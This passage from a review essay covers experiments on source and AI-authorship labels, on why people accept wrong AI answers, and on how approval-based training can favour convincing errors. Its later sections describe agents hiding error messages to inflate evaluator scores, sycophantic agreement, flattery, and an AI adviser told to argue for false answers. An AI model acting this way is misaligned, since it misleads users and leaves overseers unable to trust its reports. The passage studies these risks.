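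76% of participants rated the scientist's statement at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. These ratings don't necessarily show gullibility, because the median rating was the midpoint, a sensible answer from someone who can't tell whether a statement is true. It is also reasonable to give a scientist some credit for an obscure sentence, because much real science sounds obscure to outsiders.

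The experiment can't show whether the scientist's name raised belief or the guru's lowered it, because it had no unlabelled condition. If people would have rated the nonsense 4.0 without a name, ratings of 4.7 for the scientist and 4.0 for the guru would mean that the scientist's name raised belief, while ratings of 4.0 and 3.3 would mean that the guru's lowered it. The difference is 0.70 in both cases. Hovland and Weiss pointed out the same gap in 1951 and called for a neutral baseline.

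The evidence is mixed on whether the guru's name lowered ratings. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that ratings of the guru varied more between people and countries than ratings of the scientist, which suggests that opinions about gurus account for much of the variation in the gap. They also cite an experiment in which people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to a famous name, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, than when it had no label. If a spiritual leader's name can raise ratings too, the guru's name may not have lowered them. But famous names may affect ratings differently from the unfamiliar ones most participants saw in the 24-country experiment.

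### Labels matter most when readers are unsure

Those participants couldn't check nonsense against memory, so they had little except the source to judge it by. When statements are meaningful, readers who know the subject should need the label less. Rouet, Ros and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When Does Source Information Help?* with 102 French-speaking students. A typical statement was about James Bond and came from either a producer of spy films or a wine maker. Some statements were clearly true (Bond is an English spy), some clearly false (Bond is a female character) and some uncertain for most people (Bond is an orphan). The students judged each one true or false.

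Readers called 70% of the uncertain statements true when the source was competent and 50% when it was not. The source changed their judgments of clearly true or clearly false statements by only about 6 percentage points. Rouet and colleagues infer that readers first test a statement against what they know, as the knowledge-check view holds, and turn to the source when that fails.

Readers could produce a similar pattern without switching if they always combined their knowledge with the source. Suppose a competent source multiplies the odds that a statement is true by 2.3. (Odds are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false.) A statement at 50% would then rise to 70%, as in the experiment, but one at 86% would rise only to about 93%. The students' answers to clearly true statements rose by nearly that much. The explanation fits clearly false statements less well, because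 the same multiplier would raise them from about 14% to 27%, and the students' answers rose only to about 20%. The students do seem to have given the source less weight when they knew a statement was false, although the difference is smaller than the raw rises of 20 and 6 points suggest.

In either case, a label will affect an evaluator's verdict most on subjects the evaluator knows least about. This helps only if the source really is more reliable. A film producer probably knows more about Bond than a wine maker does, so trusting the producer was sensible.

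### AI labels on policy, news and science

The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and similar bills have come before the US Congress. One hope is that readers will examine labelled text more critically.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found no sign that an AI label made messages less persuasive. They had GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, write messages supporting four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and corrected any factual errors by hand. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

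Reading a message raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the label made no significant difference to their support. The estimated effect of the AI label was −1.0 points compared with the human label (95% confidence interval −2.9 to 0.8) and 0.1 points compared with no label (−1.7 to 2.0). The comparison with no label is the relevant one for a labelling law, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. Its interval is consistent with an AI label cancelling up to about a sixth of a message's effect, but not much more. Readers' ratings of the message's accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

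Other experiments did find lower accuracy ratings. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half also saw a line at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated the article. They rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower than the others did on a five-point scale, about 4% of the range. They were also slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but no less likely to support it.

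The drop in perceived accuracy may have come partly from unfamiliarity. About half of the people Wang and colleagues asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The drop was about 0.16 points smaller when the researchers first explained what generative AI was and that news organisations had begun to use it. They had expected the explanation to make the drop larger.

Wang and colleagues present their result as a replication of earlier ones, including that of Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people were more sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Altay and Gilardi attribute this to people taking "AI-generated" to mean that a machine did all the work. If they are right, part of the effect is of the kind Asch described, because readers infer from the label how the text was produced, and may be wrong.

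In a 2024 experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight short health posts written in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-4 had written all of them, four from accurate articles and four from rumours that scientists had debunked. The survey software placed a red notice above a random selection of the posts, stating that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility ratings of accurate posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and raised those of false posts, apparently by about 0.7 points, so readers became worse at telling accurate posts from false ones.

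The researchers suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false claims seem more factual, but also as cold, which makes good explanations seem worse. A simpler possibility is that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement, so they gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale. The researchers had used a small pretest to select accurate posts that people found credible and false posts that people found unconvincing. A move towards the middle would therefore lower the ratings of the accurate posts and raise those of the false ones, even if nobody believed that AI was objective.

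The experiment used only two false posts on each of two topics, so the result could also depend on details of the texts. It shows that an AI label can impair people's judgement of what is true, but one study with so few posts doesn't show how often this happens.

### Labels on stories and literary style

Labels might be expected to matter more where there is no fact to get right. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. For each style, people saw both versions and chose the one that matched it better. The 556 participants each saw one of three sets of labels:

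| Labels | Share of choices that went to GPT-4's version |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, with GPT-4's version presented as Queneau's | 61.5% |

Swapping the correct labels changed the result by 13.7 percentage points. People slightly preferred GPT-4 without labels and had no clear preference with correct labels, so a company and its critics could each run a comparison that looked fair and report different winners.

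This experiment has an unlabelled condition, but it can't separate a penalty for AI from a bonus for humans. Every labelled pair had one version labelled as AI and one as human, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. The human label also named Queneau, a celebrated author, so his fame may explain some of the shift. Haverals and Martin tested more neutral labels, but only with AI models as judges.

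The effect was limited for a lipogram, a text that avoids a certain letter, in this case "e". Readers could check this rule, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, but only 6 of 33 did when the labels were swapped and it was presented as Queneau's. The numbers are small, but they fit the finding that labels matter less when readers can judge the content for themselves.

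Haverals and Martin also had 13 AI models make the same choices, and swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 points. In a second experiment, models explained their choices, which offers some evidence about the change of meaning that interested Asch. With correct labels, one model praised the translator's phonetic spelling of a Cockney accent for its "deep commitment". Another model, told that an AI had written the same passage, called it "nearly incomprehensible". When a model cited the style's formal rules under both sets of labels, it used them to favour a different text about 30% of the time. Some of these reversals probably happened because models don't always give the same answer twice. The models also wrote their explanations after choosing, so the reasons they gave may not be what caused their choices. The human participants gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether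 theirs would have changed in the same way.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found a weaker result with short stories. 254 Americans each read one AI-written story of about 200 words, presented with a human writer's name, an AI system's name or no author. On a seven-point scale that combined creativity, enjoyment and similar qualities, the average ratings were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with none. These differences were not statistically significant, and the experiment had too few participants to detect a small effect.

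Readers estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when they thought a person had written it, and 6 minutes when they thought an AI had. People who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more, but this is only a correlation, and enjoying a story may lead people to assume that it took longer. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried the AI label, but the label had little or no such effect on AI enthusiasts. An average effect near zero can therefore hide real effects on some readers.

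### Why the results conflict

| | What people read | What they judged | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | One accurate policy message | Support for the policy, accuracy | None detected |
| Wang and colleagues | One news article | Accuracy, support for the policy | Lower accuracy, same support |
| Chinese experiment | Four true and four false posts | Credibility | Lower for true posts, higher for false ones |
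| Haverals and Martin | Pairs of passages | Which matched the style better | Fewer choices of the AI version |
| Todasco and Cesare | One short story | Creativity, enjoyment and similar qualities | None detected |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Wang and colleagues found both results in the same readers, who judged the article less accurate than other readers did but supported the policy just as much. An opinion about a policy also depends on values and earlier beliefs, so finding one article slightly less accurate might not change it, or might change it too little to measure.

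This can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found no significant difference. The wording of their labels may be the reason. Gallegos and colleagues described the author as an "expert" AI model and compared it with a human expert, while Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT without praising it. If readers object to AI text because they doubt the AI's competence, the word "expert" could remove much of the objection. None of these experiments compared the two wordings on the same text, so this is a guess.

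Whether participants could compare texts probably matters too. Haverals and Martin put two labels side by side, and the Chinese participants saw labelled and unlabelled posts in turn. People in the other experiments saw one text and at most one label, and a single label is easy to overlook. Todasco and Cesare excluded 14% of their participants for misremembering the stated author, although the name appeared directly above the story.

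The unlabelled condition is also not fully neutral, because many readers guess who wrote the text. When Gallegos and colleagues named no author, 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. An AI label adds less information when more readers already assume that unlabelled text comes from AI. The experiments on policy, news and science all took place in 2024, so the effect of a label may be larger or smaller now that many more people use AI.

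### Lower ratings and better judgement

An AI label is useful against errors if it helps readers tell true text from false. A general fall in ratings doesn't show that it does. The table gives invented numbers for four groups of readers judging whether posts are true.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Correct verdicts if 90% of posts are true | Correct verdicts if 30% are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
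| No label | 80% | 40% | 78% | 66% |
| Label makes readers doubt everything more | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Label helps readers spot false posts | 80% | 25% | 79.5% | 76.5% |
| Label misleads readers, as in China | 75% | 50% | 72.5% | 57.5% |

General doubt lowers both the hit rate and the false positive rate. With these numbers, it improves readers' verdicts only when more than half of the posts are false, so it makes them worse when a source is mostly accurate.

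The experiments with AI labels provide no evidence that the labels help readers find errors. Most of them can't distinguish general doubt from better judgement, because Gallegos and colleagues removed the errors from their messages, Wang and colleagues used no false version of their article, and the experiments with stories used text that has no factual answer. Altay and Gilardi found that labels made readers doubt true headlines as well as false ones, and the Chinese experiment found that readers became worse at telling true from false.

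An AI label probably doesn't directly help readers tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, because it is the same on both. But when human and AI text are mixed, readers could use the label to doubt whichever kind is less reliable. It could also prompt them to look a claim up. In most of the experiments, participants gave a judgement straight after reading, so the results provide little evidence about whether labels lead people to check claims elsewhere.

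These results are a reason to hide authorship from evaluators when they compare human and AI work. Knowing the author is less of a problem in RLHF, where evaluators often compare two answers that they know came from AI. The label may make them harsher or more lenient towards both answers, but it gives neither an advantage, so it can't explain why they choose the wrong one.

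## Why wrong AI answers convince people

Recognising that an AI wrote a text is a different ability from recognising that the text is wrong. A reader may notice that the horseshoe crab passage sounds like a language model and still believe its claim about cobalt, while a biologist may see at once that the metal is wrong without knowing who or what wrote the passage. Many experiments on whether AI text fools people measure only whether they can tell that an AI wrote it.

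### Recognising AI writing

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made text, images or voices from human ones. Most groups did little better than guessing, and text was the hardest. Ramos drew 34 accuracy estimates from the studies. Accuracy was reliably above chance in all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text.

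That count makes readers look somewhat worse than they are. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, not the number of judgements, so a study with few judges could hardly show that they beat chance. In one such study, two people who rate applications to a physical therapy course identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet the margin was too wide to rule out guessing. Across all the studies of personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts, however, accuracy averaged 58%.

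In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 untrained people whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a model. They were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was its successor, GPT-3. People who judged GPT-3 explained their choices by form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as by content. Some cited spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. Brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best.

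Long practice seems to help more. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a study in which people who used language models daily for their own writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific cues in the text.

Even if readers could always recognize AI-written text, this would do little to protect them from errors, because recognition, like an AI label, does not distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

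Dibia analysed 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books and found that some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. A reader who thinks of AI text this way may not suspect a wrong answer that is detailed and well written.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues tested the second ability more directly, in four experiments on whether people follow wrong advice. They wrote 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The options were day 5 and the correct answer, day 9.

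Participants first answered all 30 questions and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most of the experiments the adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, both now superseded). The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

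The third experiment was the hardest test for the adviser. For the fifth conversation, the researchers chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser had to argue for a wrong answer. Some students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint from the assistant naming an answer. The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer:

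| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to discount an adviser that kept being wrong. Students without feedback did not, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, since each figure in the table comes from only 39 to 61 students. Feedback also made an adviser's one error more persuasive when the adviser had a good record. Students who had seen it proved right four times accepted its wrong answer 67% of the time.

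Overall, conversations changed 42% of the answers and hints changed 17%, so much of the persuasion must have come from what the adviser wrote, not just from knowing that an AI had picked the other answer.

People were easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question on which the student had little confidence, and the adviser was right about half the time:

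| Share of students who switched | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

The instructions warned all students that the adviser might not always be correct. Four wrong answers in a row still made no visible difference to students who never learned that the answers were wrong. Even among those who did learn, 61% switched to the adviser's answer.

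The percentages are a poor guide to everyday life. The researchers chose hard questions, on which 90 other students averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. They told participants not to look anything up and excluded those who admitted doing so, although a search would have settled many of the questions. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The adviser was also trying to persuade them, whereas an ordinary chatbot has no instruction to defend its mistakes. But the need for feedback probably extends beyond this experiment, because people mostly ask about things they don't know, and often nobody tells them later whether the answer was right.

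### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everybody got feedback. People ended up choosing the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human. These figures include conversations in which they had agreed with the adviser from the start. In first conversations where they disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time.

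The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, sometimes on a question they had got wrong themselves. The study therefore compared a capable model with untrained people, and an expert such as a physics teacher might have done much better.

A good record made people more likely to follow the AI. On the last question, they followed it 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right on half the earlier questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans may have been unable to explain even correct answers convincingly, which would have cancelled the benefit of having been right.

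The experiment also shows that recognising an AI does little to protect people. Nobody told the participants what kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the AI correctly judged that it was one. It still persuaded 69% of them on the last question.

### A small advantage for the truth

An AI arguing for a false answer often persuades people, even though the weakness of its case could reveal the error. Jones and colleagues combined the conversations from all four experiments that allowed a fair comparison between right and wrong answers, including 677 in which the AI disagreed with the participant. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one.

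These figures work like a hit rate and a false positive rate, and they are close together. If such an adviser were wrong half the time, about 47% of the changes it caused in people's answers would be for the worse.

The truth's advantage grew with people's confidence in their original answer, from about one percentage point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. Most of this increase came from people who had been right, whose chance of being persuaded fell from 82% to 60% over that range. For people who had been wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%. This fits the knowledge-check view, since a confident correct answer often rests on knowledge that conflicts with the adviser's argument. But people can be just as confident without such knowledge. When participants said they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time.

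Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at first, but they were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Self-ratings are a crude measure of expertise, and few participants called themselves advanced, so the study provides little evidence about specialists.

Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 33% of the time when they argued for a wrong one. In the same experiment, the AI persuaded people 78% and 63% of the time. The drop looks larger for humans, but the experiment had too few conversations to establish that it was. The human advisers were least persuasive when they had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves, perhaps because they struggled to defend something they didn't believe.

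The AI had difficulty arguing for false answers partly because it sometimes gave up. It did so in 8% of the conversations in which it had to argue for a false answer, and in 54% of those about the sourdough starter, where the arithmetic is simple. It almost never gave up when its answer was true. Excluding the conversations in which it gave up reduced the overall advantage of true answers to just below statistical significance.

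People also failed to judge the AI by the errors they noticed. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who received no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet by the fifth conversation they were as ready to follow an adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right. They seem to have rejected individual claims without concluding that the source was unreliable. On the default-trust view, noticing a mistake should make a person more suspicious of the source's next claims, but here it apparently took an outside authority to do that.

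### Length, confidence and technical detail

The arguments in these conversations varied in many ways at once, so the experiments can't show which features persuaded people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* separated two features, length and expressed confidence. In it, 301 Americans read answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o had given to exam and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

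The study measured how often readers' estimates were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Readers of the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' own internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

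The researchers then had the models explain their answers at different lengths. The shortest version, about nine words, gave the answer and the model's confidence in it. The longest had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Longer explanations made readers more confident but did not improve their score. Readers scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest version, a difference that could be due to chance.

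Confident wording also had a strong effect on how likely readers thought an answer was to be correct. Their estimates were highest for answers that began "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure", and lowest for "I am not sure". The researchers chose the wording without regard to whether the answer was right, so it was no guide to correctness.

Readers are sensible to take such wording seriously if it reflects the model's real confidence. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, presumably because knowing that one answer is doubtful doesn't reveal which other answer is right. Readers had chosen the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the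 model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) points to a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Among people who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence, accuracy appears to have risen from 62% to 70%, while their average confidence rose about twice as much, from 69% to 85%.

An explanation can also seem to support an answer without doing so. When asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that it is their velocity. One of its short explanations was that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". But collisions conserve momentum, not velocity, and the fact that velocity is a vector is irrelevant. A reader who remembers a little school physics will recognise all the words, and may mistake that familiarity for understanding.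 The explanation would have sounded just as good if the answer had been wrong.

Numbers can have the same effect. One of Jones and colleagues' questions asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size. The AI repeatedly got the scaled height of Everest wrong, even when it was arguing for the right answer. It gave a height of about 0.15 millimetres on a ball 57 millimetres across, but the correct figure is about 0.04 millimetres. To notice the error, a reader would have to know the size of the Earth and do the division.

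GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, and human advisers used it in 13% of theirs. This difference does not clearly explain why the AI was more persuasive, because conversations with mathematics were not reliably more likely to succeed across the experiments. The models also used mathematics more often when they were arguing for the right answer, so it was a weak sign that the answer was right.

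Flattery was a better predictor of whether the AI would persuade a participant. The odds were about 2.5 times as high when the AI's first message flattered the participant, after the researchers controlled for how the participant opened the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, flattery is a clear example of something that makes an answer more convincing regardless of whether it is right.

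A developer could remove some of these features, for instance by asking for short answers in a neutral tone, but that would also remove useful explanations. A long answer gives an expert more to check and may include the step where the reasoning fails, but it only gives more reasons to believe to someone who can't check it. Length, like fluency and repetition, is most harmful when readers have no better way to judge an answer.

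### AI-generated misinformation

Research on deliberate misinformation covers many more people. A 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, combined 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, people in the more recent experiments rated AI-generated text as more accurate and credible but had become more sceptical of false images and videos.

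Two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), make a stronger claim in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. They write that people now often find false AI text more believable than true information. They also think the experiments may understate the danger, because most used fixed passages and chatbots seem to persuade people more. Jones and colleagues' third experiment is consistent with this, since conversations had a larger effect than hints.

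The trend comes from comparing different experiments, so changes in their topics or participants could explain some of it. Most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe. A person trying to deceive can also choose the most believable falsehoods, whereas a model's accidental errors include some that nobody would believe.

The most consistent remedy was to give people information before they saw the false text, such as a reminder that AI systems make mistakes or a prompt to think about accuracy. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If half of readers believed a false claim and their ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would leave 33% to 43% still believing it.

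Some warnings, like some labels, only make people doubt everything more. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Afterwards people called more online news false, but they were no better at telling true news from false.

General distrust may also fail to protect people from a particular text. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants, in which a misleading AI-written article swayed people's reasoning whether they thought its source was a human or an AI. Warning people in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the misinformation significantly reduced that influence, and combining the correction with the warning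 removed it. Readers learn from a correction which claim is wrong, as Jones and colleagues' students did from feedback, but after a warning they still have to find the error.

### How often models guess

A model that admits it doesn't know gives the reader exactly the warning that a fluent wrong answer lacks. Current models differ greatly in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that compares AI models, measures it with difficult factual questions, 3,000 of them according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company calls its measure the hallucination rate:

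hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In the autumn of 2026, the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, on an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

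A reader needs a different figure, the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The reader can work this out from the test's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, more than any other model, and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong and answered the other 10% partially or not at all. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

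A reader who believed every full answer would be misled by about one in four from Claude Fable 5.1 and one in fourteen from Gemini 4 Carbon, even though Claude Fable 5.1 answered more of the questions correctly. The questions are much harder than most that people ask, so everyday error rates should be lower. But readers are also least able to notice mistakes in answers to hard questions.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly. Models have since improved. The company designed the score to penalise wrong answers because tests that count only right ones encourage guessing, since a guess may earn a point and admitting ignorance never does.

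## What happens when human approval is the score or the training target

Human approval can encourage guessing in the same way. An evaluator who finds a wrong answer convincing gives it as much credit as a right one, while an honest "I don't know" may get none.

### Two ways to raise an approval rate

The approval rate depends on the model's accuracy (*a*), the evaluators' hit rate (*H*) and their false positive rate (*F*):

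approval = a × H + (1 − a) × F

Suppose a model is right half the time and evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers. At the 46.7% false positive rate that Wen and colleagues measured before RLHF, the approval rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.467, or about 63%. At the 70.2% they measured afterwards, it rises to about 75%, even though the model is still right only half the time. The last row of the table shows how accurate the model would have to become to reach 75% honestly.

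| | Accuracy | False positive rate | Approval | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 46.7% | 63% | 37% |
| Wrong answers become more convincing | 50% | 70.2% | 75% | 47% |
| More answers are correct | 85% | 46.7% | 75% | 9% |

The more convincing a model's errors are, the less approval it gains by correcting them. At the starting point, each extra percentage point of accuracy raises approval by *H* − *F*, a third of a point, while each extra point on the false positive rate raises it by 1 − *a*, half a point. Once the false positive rate reaches 70.2%, an extra point of accuracy adds only a tenth of a point. A perfect model would then get 80% approval, five points more than a model that is wrong half the time.

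The equation doesn't show which change is easier to make, and how much each one raises approval depends on the task. If the model is right 95% of the time, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point raises approval by only 0.05 points. Making errors more convincing therefore raises approval most on tasks that the model often gets wrong.

### How training can favour convincing errors

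Nobody has to want convincing errors for RLHF to produce them. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores, *r*, into the chance that an evaluator prefers one answer to the other:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer the horseshoe crab passage, which has the wrong metal (cobalt) and an invented citation, to a short answer with the right metal (copper). To match that share, the passage's score must be 0.85 higher than the correct answer's. Training then treats this difference as if it were a real difference in quality.

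The effect also spreads to other subjects. If evaluators often prefer answers that sound confident and include a citation, the reward model will tend to give such answers high scores on questions no evaluator has seen. Some of the language model's answers happen to be more convincing than others, and training makes those more common even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

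Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this argument in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, for evaluators who see only part of what an AI did. In their main example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log of the results. The agent can suppress error messages, and if the installation then fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never attempted it.

An agent can get a higher score by hiding an error, even when the evaluator penalizes hidden failures more than visible ones. Suppose an evaluator would give 0 if the agent left the computer untouched, −5 for a failure with a visible error message, and −6 for a failure the agent hid. If there is no error message, the evaluator has to guess whether the agent did nothing or hid a failure. An evaluator who thinks the probability of a hidden failure is *p* would give −6*p* on average, which is better than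 −5 unless *p* is above 83%. If the evaluator considers the two explanations equally likely, a log without an error message gets −3 and a log with one gets −5, so RLHF would train the agent to hide its errors.

The general proof compares the true value of what a model does with the value that evaluators infer from what they see. Evaluators overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others, so on average:

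apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

If we replace the truly best model with the one evaluators rate best, apparent value rises and true value falls, unless each model is best by both standards. This widens the gap on the left, and the right side can grow to match only if evaluators overestimate more, underestimate less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first result "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification" when the model sacrifices true value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Making evaluators more suspicious is therefore not enough to solve the problem, because if evaluators distrust every silent log, the agent learns to produce long logs that they would rather not read.

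When answers are either right or wrong, the overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and the underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. In the earlier example, approval exceeds accuracy by 13 points at first (23 points of wrong answers approved minus 10 points of right answers rejected), and by 25 points after the false positive rate rises.

Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily help. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so even unlimited ratings of logs can't show how much evaluators would mind the suppression. The theorem assumes unlimited ratings from an evaluator with consistent preferences, and it describes the model that gets the best possible score. It proves that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is or how much it would affect a real training run. The proof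 directly covers only evaluators who are missing information, but those who see a complete answer and lack the time or knowledge to check it are probably in a similar position.

### Confident answers and agreeable answers

Evidence that ratings reward the wrong features goes back to much weaker models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers to mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make the models sound cautious or authoritative, then checked a sample of the answers themselves.

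| Tone of the answers | Workers found factual errors in | The researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages seem to rest on about 60 answers for each tone, so the true error rates may differ less than they do in the table. But the gap between workers and researchers is too large to be chance. Workers were told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but few can have checked much when the pay was £0.60 for each pair of answers.

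Other workers, who had not been asked to look for errors, rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered these ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. When the researchers told models to sound unsure, the share of answers that workers classed as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for guessing instead of refusing when it lacks the answer.

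Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may strike people as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar ratings. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that the AI company Anthropic had used to train its models. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more polite, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. However, truthfulness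 also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

The researchers then directly tested whether people prefer truth or agreement, using 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that explained the mistake and one that convincingly endorsed it. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Vanity can't explain their mistakes, because they were judging somebody else's misconception. The knowledge-check view can explain them, because the workers had less knowledge to test the harder claims against.

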